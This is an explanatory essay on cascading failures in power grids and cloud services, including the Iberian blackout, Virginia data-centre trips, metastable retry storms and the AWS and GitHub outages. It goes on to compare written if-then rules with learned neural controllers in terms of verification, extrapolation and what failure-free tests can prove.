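The investigators' simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the rotating mass that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. Albustami and Taha reproduced the cascade mechanism on a simulated grid. On four smaller test grids, fast reactive corrections prevented further trips whenever such corrections were feasible according to their method. The operators' corrections appear to have used up some of the grid's margin, and weak voltage control let the trips use up the rest.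 ENTSO-E's briefing does not quantify either share.

ENTSO-E thinks the damping measures worked, but EPRI calculated that damping was close to zero during the oscillations and called the measures relatively ineffective. Two Spanish electricity generators, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica, which has its own interest in the outcome, blames generators for tripping incorrectly and failing to control voltage.

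The evidence for the cascade's early steps is also incomplete. The investigators could not establish why most of the plants tripped, in many cases because the owners had no fault recordings. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes their warning that some clocks were too inaccurate to establish the exact order of events. It is well supported that trips raised the voltage and caused more trips in the final seconds, but the claim that the Granada trip caused the Badajoz trips 19 seconds later is more of an inference.

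The accounts of the blackout describe human operators, protection relays, conventional plant controls and automatic load shedding, but no learned controller. The blackout is evidence of how corrections interact on a grid with little margin, and does not show whether learned controllers would have done better or worse.

### Data centres leaving the grid together

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in Virginia disconnected from the grid in response to a fault on one power line. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, attributes most of the loss to an interaction between two automatic rules.

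The first rule was that the line's controls disconnect it briefly after a fault and then try to reconnect it, because many line faults clear by themselves. In this case, a device that protects against lightning had failed and caused a permanent short circuit. The controls made three attempts at each end, and every attempt reconnected the line to the short circuit. Both ends made their first attempt at the same moment, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, including the one from the original fault. The protection cleared the fault correctly each time, in 42 to 66 milliseconds.

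The data centres applied the second rule. Batteries or flywheels keep their computers running through a short dip, and many sites then return to the grid automatically. But some sites also count dips, and after three within about a minute they switch to backup power until someone reconnects them to the grid by hand.

About 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. The voltage had been low for a total of 0.17 seconds, yet most of that load stayed disconnected for hours. With longer pauses between reconnection attempts, the count of dips might never have reached three. NERC now advises grid companies to consider such loads when they set those pauses.

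The grid suddenly had surplus generation. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz, and voltage rose to 1.07 times its nominal value. Operators disconnected capacitors to bring the voltage down. NERC found no serious threat to reliability.

This was mainly a common-cause failure. The sites disconnected because they measured the same dips and applied similar rules, not because they pushed one another off the grid. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the sites tripped together because the industry had copied its designs from campus to campus. Within each building, the transfer to backup power looked like a success. The counting schemes are written rules, but copies of a single learned policy could also respond alike because they share a design.

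A larger event on 22 July 2026 had a second stage. According to preliminary findings published by PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, another line fault led data centres drawing 2,970 MW to switch to backup power. This raised the grid voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. The first group's disconnections shared a common cause, the line fault, while the second group's were a cascade step by the test above because they responded to the disturbance the first group had created.

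The disturbance spread no further, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes by reducing generation and lowering the voltage. Total demand had fallen by about 3,800 MW, the largest event of this kind that PJM has recorded. Six days earlier, federal regulators had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads, but PJM does not expect the rules on staying connected through voltage dips until 2027.

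## Overload that continues after its cause has gone

PJM had its grid back within limits nine minutes after the July 2026 disturbance. An overloaded cloud service can take much longer to recover. In some outages, the service still fails a large share of requests even though engineers have repaired the original fault and customer demand is no higher than usual.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave the name "metastable failure" to overload that continues after its cause has gone. *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (Brooker, 2021) quotes their definition: a trigger pushes a system with an uncontrolled source of load into "a bad state that persists even when the trigger is removed". *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary overload, in which throughput recovers once the shock has passed.

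A metastable failure also differs from an overshoot, in which a controller turns a shortage into a surplus. A service in a metastable failure is short of capacity at the start and stays short, often because an attempted correction makes the shortage worse. For example, a client (a program that sends requests to the service) resends a request that got no reply. The retry helps if the network lost the first request, but it adds to the overload if the server did not reply because it already had too many requests.

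The two kinds of failure can overlap. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that a definition of metastable failure based on overload is too narrow. They count an incident at a large gaming platform as metastable because the system itself sustained an oscillation in the number of active servers. The cases below all involve overload.

### Triggers and sustaining effects

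*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three states of a service. A stable service has a low enough load to recover from any temporary overload. A vulnerable service handles its normal load, but a temporary overload can tip it into the third state, metastable failure. The trigger may be a burst of traffic or a loss of servers. A feedback loop called a sustaining effect keeps the load above capacity after the trigger has gone.

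Some effects that sustain an overload add load, while others reduce capacity. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second, and a cache in front of it stores recent answers and handles 90 per cent of requests. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database, which times out. The cache refills only when the database answers, so it stays empty. Operators accept this risk because running without the cache would take ten times the database capacity.

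Twitter's engineers ran into a capacity-reducing loop during a load test on a busy day. In a shorter article with the same title, Huang and colleagues trace it to garbage collection, which reclaims memory a program no longer needs. A longer queue left more data in memory, so garbage collection took more processor time, which slowed the jobs and lengthened the queue further. Operators cut the load to more than 20 per cent below its pre-peak level, but the queue was still over 50 per cent longer than before the peak, and the success rate kept falling. The service recovered only after they restarted it.

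### How retries sustain an overload

Suppose a service can process 100 requests a second and its clients make 80 calls a second. A client retries a failed call up to three times, so one call can produce four attempts. As long as attempts stay below 100 a second, every call succeeds.

Once attempts exceed 100 a second, a queue forms and many clients give up before their answers arrive. The servers keep working on those abandoned calls. Brooker points out that throughput can look excellent at this stage even though nobody is waiting for the results. Suppose useful throughput falls to 60 answers a second.

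Let A be the number of attempts per second and p the probability that an attempt fails. With 60 useful answers a second,

p = 1 − 60/A

A client makes a second attempt with probability p, a third with probability p² and a fourth with probability p³, so

A = 80(1 + p + p² + p³)

A call fails completely only if all four attempts fail, so 80(1 − p⁴) calls per second eventually succeed. This rate must equal 60, which gives p⁴ = 1/4, so p is about 0.71 and A is about 205.

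Suppose a brief fault pushes attempts to 101 a second. Applying the two equations repeatedly gives 131, then 160, 181, 193 and 199, and the number settles near 205. Repairing the fault then does not end the overload, because even at full strength the service can process only 100 attempts a second. A quarter of all calls fail even after four attempts. Without retries, attempts would return to 80 a second when the fault ended, and the overload would clear. One retry per call is enough to sustain the overload, at 120 attempts a second.

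The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so a call that has failed once is no more likely than any other to fail again. In practice failures tend to cluster, because a retry sent a moment later often meets the same full queue. Clustering changes the number of attempts, but the total stays well above capacity. If 60 calls succeed each second, they need at least 60 attempts, and the 20 that fail use all four of theirs, for a total of at least 140 attempts a second.

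The service ran normally at 80 calls a second before the fault, but under the same equations it now recovers only if demand falls below about 62. At 70 calls a second, clients would still send 156 attempts a second. The alternative to cutting demand is to add about 30 per cent more servers.

An autoscaler could supply those servers and end up with too many. If it counts attempts and aims for 60 per cent use, it will order capacity for 342 attempts a second when it sees 205. Once the new servers have cleared the overload, the retries stop, and the remaining 80 calls a second need capacity for only 133.

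Huang and colleagues derive a general limit on the load at which a service is certain to recover:

stable load = normal capacity / (w_L × w_C)

Here w_L is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide capacity. In the example, w_L is 4 and, if we count wasted work as lost capacity, w_C is 100/60, so the formula gives 15 calls a second. This is far below the actual boundary of about 62 because the formula assumes that every call uses all its attempts. A service that never stops retrying has no stable load.

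Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated that last case. Their server could process 35 requests per time step, demand was 30, and a client repeated every unanswered request every four steps without limit. The service recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one the number of unanswered requests kept growing even though demand had returned to 30. This was partly because the server spent its time on repeats of requests it had already answered.

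Making clients wait longer after each failure removed the problem in this model. Serving new requests before retries also removed it, without the longer waits. Farahbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the order in which a server does its work matters more than the amount of load. Brooker is less hopeful about priorities because many real systems have no clear order of importance, or none that the business would accept.

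Engineers add retries because retries lower the error rate on ordinary days. A team that watches only the error rate will conclude that more retries make the service better. Brooker warns that adding retries can also turn a small outage into a retry storm, an overload that consists largely of repeated requests.

### How common metastable failures are

Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports. The Twitter case brought the total to 22, across 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable, and one failure at IBM lasted more than three days. Operators most often recovered by shedding load (refusing or slowing some requests).

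The classification relies partly on judgement because many reports left out details, and Huang and colleagues mark some cases as only plausible. The survey also covers only outages severe enough for a company to publish a report, so it cannot show how often a loop starts and dies out unnoticed. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as a rare cause of failure but a surprisingly common one in widely reported cloud outages.

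### AWS, October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault in one database service started a 14.5-hour outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) describes the sequence of events.

The database, DynamoDB, supports many other AWS services. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan of which addresses to publish. Three independent copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, publish these plans, so updates can continue if one copy fails.

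An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one published. That night, one Enactor had unusually long delays after this check. While it worked slowly through its list, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor published the latest and began deleting old ones. At about the same time, the slow Enactor published its outdated plan for DynamoDB's main regional address, overwriting the newer one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted the outdated plan, which removed every network address for that entry.

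The slow Enactor had acted on an outdated measurement, which is also how delay causes trouble in a feedback loop. The deletion left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. The addresses disappeared at 11:48 pm and were back at 2:25 am, but the outage continued for almost twelve more hours.

The next failure was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. A system called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) tracks the state of each physical server by holding a lease on it, which it maintains with a check every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

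When DynamoDB returned, DWFM tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that the work timed out, and DWFM queued more attempts. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several measures, engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting selected DWFM machines at 4:14 am. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

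This closely fits the definition of a metastable failure, although AWS does not use the term. DynamoDB had been back for almost two hours when the restarts began, and DWFM still could not make progress. Engineers restored it by clearing queues and limiting work, and AWS does not mention adding capacity. This suggests the queued work was keeping the system down.

The delay left a large backlog for another system, Network Manager, which distributes the settings that connect each new virtual machine to the network. From 6:21 am it fell behind, and new machines started without working connections. This was closer to an ordinary overload. Engineers reduced the load, the backlog drained, and new machines were connecting at normal speed by 10:36 am.

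Meanwhile, the late network settings had disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread requests across servers. A health-check system tests the machines behind each load balancer and removes any that fail. It was bringing new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so checks failed even when the equipment was healthy. The results alternated between failure and success, so the system repeatedly removed machines from DNS and put them back.

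The alternating results added load to the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from an Availability Zone, one of the separate groups of data centres in a region. Failover took healthy capacity out of service, and customers saw connection errors where the remaining capacity could not carry their traffic. At 9:36 am engineers disabled automatic failover, which restored the capacity and ended the errors.

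These errors do not clearly count as metastable, because their original cause, the late network settings, lasted for an hour after the errors ended. Engineers ended the errors by stopping the failover while that cause was still present, which suggests that this correction contributed to them.

Automatic repairs also disrupted Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. When the credentials of some Redshift machines expired, Redshift's automation tried to replace the machines. EC2 could not supply new ones, so the affected clusters were stuck partway through replacement and could not process queries. AWS finished recovering the clusters at 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB's addresses were restored.

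AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned a velocity control to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during failover.

### GitHub, August 2026

GitHub, which hosts software projects, had two long outages in August 2026, and retries slowed recovery from both. Its availability report for that month describes them (GitHub 2026).

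The first, on 6 August, began with a routine update to GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as software tests. Replacing the running copies of the program briefly reduced capacity at one site, and the traffic that moved elsewhere overloaded the remaining sites. Engineers reversed the update, which confirmed that the new code was not at fault.

Engineers spent roughly two hours adding capacity and limiting incoming work. As the core services recovered, a bug assigned cancelled jobs to the machines that run them. The machines kept retrying those jobs instead of taking valid ones, and a "self-amplifying backlog" built up. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes and ended after engineers changed the software to stop the machines from requesting invalid jobs.

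The second outage, on 17 August, started when traffic reached a new peak at a data centre in the central United States. In the full root-cause analysis on its status page, GitHub (2026) traced the outage to a sidecar, a helper program that runs beside a service and handles its network traffic. The sidecar reached its limit on simultaneous requests. The autoscaling policy tracked the load on the main service but not the sidecar's limit, so it did not add capacity.

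Requests backed up until four load-balancer machines reached their limits. Logins and other authentication checks for many services passed through these machines and began to fail. Retries overloaded the internal load balancers further. At the peak, about 20 per cent of web and API requests failed, along with about half of some file downloads.

Engineers moved part of the traffic to Northern Virginia, where servers handled it at first. Then slow replies from one internal address exposed a retry bug in VS Code, a widely used code editor. The affected service issues access tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. A single failed token operation could generate many more requests, and traffic to the service rose from its normal 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. If a loop can multiply load by ten, the formula from Huang and colleagues guarantees recovery only below a tenth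 of normal capacity, even if the servers waste no work.

Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* points out two separate retry behaviours, one directed at the load balancers and one at the token service. Engineers could not send a corrected editor to every user during the outage, so they had to reduce the traffic at GitHub's end. They cut back retries at the gateway, refused token requests at the load balancers, and then let the traffic return gradually.

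Most services had recovered by 16:36 UTC, after engineers paused the load-balancing software on all four saturated machines at once, but the token service did not recover until 21:02. This last part of the outage fits a metastable failure best, because retries kept the token service overloaded after the data centre where the trouble began had recovered. GitHub's account gives few details of how engineers found the retry loop, so it is hard to tell how much of those four hours they spent on diagnosis.

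GitHub gives two durations for the outage, both ending at 21:15. It reports 7 hours and 47 minutes in its root-cause analysis, measured from the first errors at 13:28, and 7 hours and 35 minutes in its availability report, measured from 13:40, when it opened the incident on its status page.

GitHub's chief technology officer writes in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) that both outages were failures of capacity and that neither came from a code or configuration change. The root-cause analysis cites a misconfigured scaling policy, which is compatible with this account if the mistake was already there and did no harm until traffic reached the sidecar's limit. Monthly commits, the changes that developers save to their projects, had grown from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. Growth like this can make a stable service vulnerable even if nobody changes its software. GitHub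 responded by introducing retry budgets and other limits.

A shorter incident on 26 August showed how hard it is to choose how much incoming work to cut. A burst of events overloaded a database that GitHub Actions depends on, and engineers limited the incoming work by hand because there was no automatic circuit breaker. Their first limits were slightly too high to protect the database. Once the database had recovered, they raised the limits in steps, checking the measurements each time to avoid overloading it again.

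### Readable steps that failed in combination

The published accounts from AWS and GitHub describe conventional automation and don't include a learned controller among the causes. Engineers could read the steps these systems followed. AWS could identify the check that an Enactor made too early, and GitHub could identify the limit that its scaling policy did not monitor.

Some of these steps, such as VS Code's retry behaviour, were plainly defective. Others were reasonable in isolation, since an Enactor should delete outdated plans and a load balancer should stop using a machine that does not respond. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call metastable faults "sins of composition" because each component acts to restore its own stability after a shock and thereby disturbs another. An engineer who reads the rules for one component at a time can miss a loop that runs through several.

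Researchers can predict these loops in simple cases. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing theory, simulations and emulated services in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* to work out when an example service becomes vulnerable. Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the gaming platform's cluster manager, the program that controls how many servers are active, and proved that it returns to a stable state after a specified class of shocks. They consider their method a modest first step, partly because faults are hard to locate in systems as large as those cloud companies run. Both approaches depend on knowing how each component will behave under overload, including how long a client waits for a reply and what it does when none arrives.

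## What if-then rules guarantee and learned controllers do not

In the AWS and GitHub outages, much of the automation ran as written, and the services still failed. An if-then rule therefore guarantees less than its wording suggests. Engineers may want three different guarantees from a controller, and a controller can provide one without the others.

### Three guarantees

Suppose a cooling plant has the rule "if the supply air is warmer than 27 °C, start the backup chiller". The weakest guarantee is that the rule fires whenever its condition holds. If the sensor reads 28 °C, the chiller receives a start command, even after ten years of operation. This guarantee covers only the sensor reading, so a sensor stuck at 24 °C will never start the chiller, however warm the air is. The relay on the Granada transformer tripped while the 400 kV side was well within its limit because it was measuring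 the other side.

A stronger guarantee is that the whole program meets its specification. The plant's software may contain hundreds of rules. If the specification forbids two chillers from starting in the same minute, engineers must show that no combination of those rules can make that happen. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides this work into three tasks: showing that the specification captures what people require of the system (intent), that the code does what the specification says (correctness), and that any code not derived from the requirements, such as the unused parts of a software library, has no unacceptable effect (innocuity). GitHub's autoscaler seems to have had a problem of intent, since its policy left out the sidecar's limit.

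The strongest guarantee is a closed-loop guarantee, a proof that the controller and the system it acts on stay within stated limits together. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines it for a neural-network controller over a fixed number of time steps. The system must reach its goal and never enter an unsafe state, from every permitted starting state and under every permitted disturbance. Such a proof needs a model of the system as well as the rule. Suppose a rule turns on the chiller when the supply air reaches 27 °C. If the air warms by one degree a minute and the chiller takes five minutes to start cooling, the air reaches 32 °C even though the rule fired on time. Similarly, a controller whose gain is too high for its delay can follow its rule perfectly while the swings keep growing.

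Bloomfield and Rushby use "system failures" to mean accidents that arise from unexpected interactions among components that each meet their requirements. Their examples include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They note that a faulty component can also set off such a failure.

A trained network normally returns the same output for the same input, as an if-then rule does, but it has no written condition that an engineer could compare with the output. A programmer can show that the code multiplies the network's weights correctly, but this does not show that the weights are good. The usual specification is a high average reward in training, which does not limit any single response.

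### The argument and its premises

The argument against trusting a learned controller on the strength of its test results has three premises:

1. An engineer can read a written rule and check its response to every input.
2. Training fits a network's responses to samples, and no line in the network states a limit.
3. Tests cover only some of the situations a controller can meet.

Good test results therefore do not show how a learned controller will behave in a new kind of outage. The controller might still handle the outage well, and a written rule might handle it badly.

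### Reading a written rule

The rule "for each unit of fault above 1, apply 3 units of correction, up to a maximum of 9" has three cases. Faults up to 1 get no correction, faults between 1 and 4 get a correction that grows with the fault, and larger faults get 9. An engineer can check the response to every possible fault in a minute, and the rule explicitly states the limit.

Tom Alrich, who writes about security standards for the North American grid, relies on this contrast in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* Older expert systems consisted of if-then statements taken from interviews with specialists, so people could inspect them. He argues that the grid needs 100 per cent certainty, and that because nobody can audit a large language model this way, nobody can be certain it will never invent an emergency and disconnect a line.

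Conventional software does not meet that standard either. A program with 30 independent if-statements in a row has 2³⁰ possible paths, more than a billion, and nobody reads them all. In many ordinary systems, the only guarantee is that each rule fires. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers of safety-critical systems deal with this by keeping the parts that must not fail small and separate from the rest. The first premise holds for a single rule and for a small critical program, but much less well for a large cloud service.

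Written rules still have an advantage after a failure because engineers can look for the faulty line, as AWS did. A neural network has no such line, so engineers must retrain it or put a restriction around it, and they need new evidence that either change works.

Safety standards have reflected this difference. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades them from safety integrity level 1 to level 4, the most demanding. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard's 2010 edition recommends against AI above level 1 and is neutral at level 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) describes AI as previously forbidden in the industries concerned, which is a stronger restriction than the recommendation Analog Devices reports.

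### A network with two units

Many neural networks are built from a simple function called ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A very small controller might use two of them:

u = 3·ReLU(x − 1) − 5·ReLU(x − 4)

Here x is the size of the fault and u is the correction. Suppose each unit of correction removes a third of a unit of fault.

| Fault x | Correction u | Fault after correction |
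|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 10 | −3 | 11 |

The correction peaks at 9 when the fault is 4. For larger faults, the second unit switches on, and the correction falls by 2 each time the fault grows by 1. It reaches zero at a fault of 8.5. Beyond that, the correction is negative and makes the fault worse. A fault of 10, for example, gets a correction of −3.

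Training could easily produce this network. Suppose the records contain no fault larger than 5, and in faults between 4 and 5 the operators held some reserves back, so their corrections fell from 9 to 7. The network fits every sample exactly, but nobody chose what it would do for a fault of 10.

Testing faults up to 5 would not reveal the problem, because in every test the fault shrinks or stays the same. An engineer who plotted the corrections might wonder why they fall after 4, but a pass/fail test would record only passes. The problem is not obvious from the formula either, because an engineer has to combine all four of its numbers to find the crossing at 8.5.

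Larger networks' predictions also follow nearly straight lines outside the range of the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on curved functions and found that a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in predictions outside that range along any one direction. The networks therefore failed to predict quadratic, cosine and square-root functions there, although networks can fit such curves well within the training range.

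In the same experiments, the networks extrapolated well when the correct response was a straight line and the training data covered every direction. A controller trained on shortages but never surpluses would not meet the second condition. The proof covers only very wide networks with two layers, but deeper networks behaved similarly in the experiments.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the straight lines to the outermost regions of a ReLU network's input space. These regions have no outer boundary, so the last trend continues indefinitely. Smoother units do not necessarily help. A single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, flattens out on one side, but a network of them diverged on both. In a real plant, a valve or generator would limit the size of the correction but not change its sign.

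Engineers can discourage bad responses during training by subtracting reward whenever the controller breaks a limit. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), on networks that choose operating points for power grids, warns that this gives no formal guarantee and that even small errors can breach a limit on voltage or current. Similarly, *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) notes that a controller trained to be stable at sampled states may not be stable at other states.

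### The network as a set of if-then rules

The two-unit network can be written as three rules. If the fault x is at most 1, apply no correction. If it is between 1 and 4, apply 3x − 3. If it is above 4, apply 17 − 2x. Every ReLU network has an equivalent list of rules, as *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019) explains. Each pattern of switched-on units applies in its own region of the input space, and within that region the network reduces to a linear formula.

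This is a good objection to the claim that networks and rules differ in kind, but in practice they differ in the number of rules. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with T units has at most 2ᵀ regions. An experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, used 45 networks with 300 units each, so the upper bound for each network is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ regions.

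Trained networks usually have far fewer rules. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the number typically grows as the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. With 300 units and five inputs, that suggests a scale of 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion. That is too many rules for an engineer to read, and no one wrote any of them with a purpose that a reader could check.

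A computer can sometimes check a network without listing its regions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which can prove that an output stays within a limit for every input in a given range. If an engineer used it to check that the two-unit network never applies a negative correction to a fault between 0 and 10, it would find a counterexample. This qualifies the second premise. A network has no explicit limits, but an engineer who specifies one may be able to prove that the network's output stays within it.

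Many of these proofs cover only the network, not the system it controls. For ACAS Xu, researchers had studied properties such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, command a turn". Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that such properties do not prove that the aircraft avoid each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft responds and on what the networks command next.

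Bak and Tran searched backwards from near collisions to see whether the networks could have led an aircraft into one. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed each command immediately and that the intruder flew straight. The search usually found an unsafe case within a minute. In one, the system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving away. They proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a modified system that rounded the networks' inputs.

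Closed-loop proofs are difficult in general. Detailleur, Onder and Wahby (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, note that deciding whether a closed loop is stable can be NP-hard even when the network has a single neuron. No known method therefore solves every case in a practical amount of time, though particular cases may be easy. Akinwande and colleagues, who developed a faster method, write that the best existing tools do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous systems.

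One successful proof concerns a much simpler system than a grid. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a network to choose doses of an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high concentrations. If c is the current concentration and r is the most that the next dose can add, the network must satisfy

c + r ≤ safe limit

whenever c is itself within the limit. This is a property of the network alone, which a verification tool can check. A separate proof shows that, if every dose satisfies it, the concentration never exceeds the limit however many doses follow. The result depends on a simplified model of the body, in which the peak effect of a dose has an exact formula. After an outage, a grid may no longer match the model in the proof.

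### What failure-free tests prove

When engineers cannot prove a limit, they have to rely on tests. Suppose a controller handles 3,000 outages without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001, so an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the controller fails in no more than about 0.1 per cent of outages. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.01 per cent requires 30,000 tests.

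The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that they represent the outages the controller will face in use. The two-unit network would pass any number of tests with faults up to 5. If 2 per cent of real faults are larger than 8.5, it will make 2 per cent of all faults worse, which is twenty times the bound.

This assumption is hard to meet even for a claim as modest as one failure in a thousand. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and that engineers must know how often each situation occurs there. Serious outages are also rare. A plant that had one a month would take 250 years to have 3,000 of them. Most tests therefore have to run in a simulator, where the builders decide which outages can happen and how often.

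Tests of the ACAS Xu networks show how much random testing can miss. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, choosing the conditions at random across the system's operating range. About 17 encounters per 1.5 million were unsafe, so a sample of 3,000 would probably have included none. In all the unsafe encounters, the controlled aircraft was flying at no more than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found an unsafe case at 882 feet per second.

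Test results for a learned controller can also go out of date. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. An operator who retrains a controller every month therefore has to restart the test record each time, unless there is other evidence that the new version is at least as safe. Changes in the plant can also make earlier tests less relevant. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, lists process models that drift over time among the risks of AI in industrial control.

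Even a valid bound covers only how often a controller fails, not how much damage each failure does. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent may be acceptable if a failure wastes some energy, but not if it can black out a country.

Testing alone cannot establish much lower failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a rule that, with no other information, a system that has run for n hours without a failure has about a 50% chance of running another n hours without one. Commercial aircraft need a catastrophic failure rate of about one in a billion per hour, and a single test system would have to run for around 115,000 years to show that they meet it.

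Aviation reaches such low failure rates because engineers also examine how the system works. If that examination leaves them 95 per cent confident that the design has no faults, n failure-free hours of testing support a prediction of about 10n more. Readable rules therefore allow the same amount of testing to support a longer prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby think this depth of understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning, so confidence in a learned controller has to depend more on tests.

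### Dalrymple's case against relying on tests

Dalrymple argues that tests and monitoring suit lower-stakes uses of AI but are inadequate for critical infrastructure. His first reason is that tests cover too few combinations of conditions. Engineers might test a grid controller on equipment failures in many kinds of weather, yet it could still fail when a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave while clouds reduce solar output. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations, of which 3,000 tests cover at most 0.3 per cent. Many combinations may be harmless or similar to each other, but a tester who doesn't know how the controller works cannot safely assume which ones.

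He is also concerned about how engineers respond when a test finds a fault. If a controller wrongly shuts down a power plant when demand is high, they might add a rule that prevents shutdowns above a certain demand. That rule could then block an emergency shutdown when equipment really fails. The harm in this example would come from an if-then rule working exactly as written, so the example supports checking the whole system after any change, whether or not the system contains a learned controller.

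Dalrymple also writes that tests cannot provide quantitative guarantees. This is too strong in general, since a bound of 0.1 per cent is quantitative. But it holds for the kind of event he has in mind, where a cyberattack disables several substations at once and starts a regional blackout. Nobody knows how often such attacks will happen or what form they will take, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them.

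### The case for learned flexibility

Written rules are also applied in situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee. The Spanish procedure for damping oscillations left the grid with more reactive power on a morning when voltage control was weak. The rules at the data centres in Virginia were based on counting voltage dips and did not allow for a power line that would try to reconnect six times. People could have read both sets of rules beforehand, but this would have helped only if someone had thought of the right combination of events.

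Dalrymple, who wants more AI in grid control, makes this point himself. He expects a learned controller to follow weather, demand and equipment data together, and to detect signs of trouble that operators and simple rules miss. Operators don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready and waste renewable energy. Britain's National Grid, he writes, spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. A controller that could judge the risk of a blackout more accurately could save some of that money.

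Some evidence supports this flexibility. Sirman and colleagues cite earlier work in which neural-network controllers outperformed rules when behaviour was complex and nonlinear and patients differed widely. Such a controller can respond to a combination of readings that no rule covers. But the evidence for this advantage is strongest for combinations similar to the training data, and the straight-line extrapolation that Xu and colleagues measured begins almost immediately outside that data.

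The rule with a maximum correction of 9 is also inadequate for a fault of 10, because it leaves a fault of 7. An engineer can work that out before the fault happens and keep other reserves ready. With a large network, the engineer may not know whether the correction will be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

Dalrymple would wait for mathematical guarantees, but Bloomfield and Rushby regard proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative and would rather surround the learned controller with simpler components that engineers can check. Both approaches require someone to write down the limits the system must respect, and neither would enforce a limit that nobody thought to include.

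## How learned controllers behave in unfamiliar outages

Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the situations a learned system was trained on. This can happen even if each reading is within its usual range, because the combination may be new. For example, a cooling controller may have trained on hot afternoons, and on mild days when a chiller was off for maintenance, but never on a chiller failure during a hot afternoon.

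Researchers have tested learned controllers on simulated power grids, where they can run the same fault with and without the controller.

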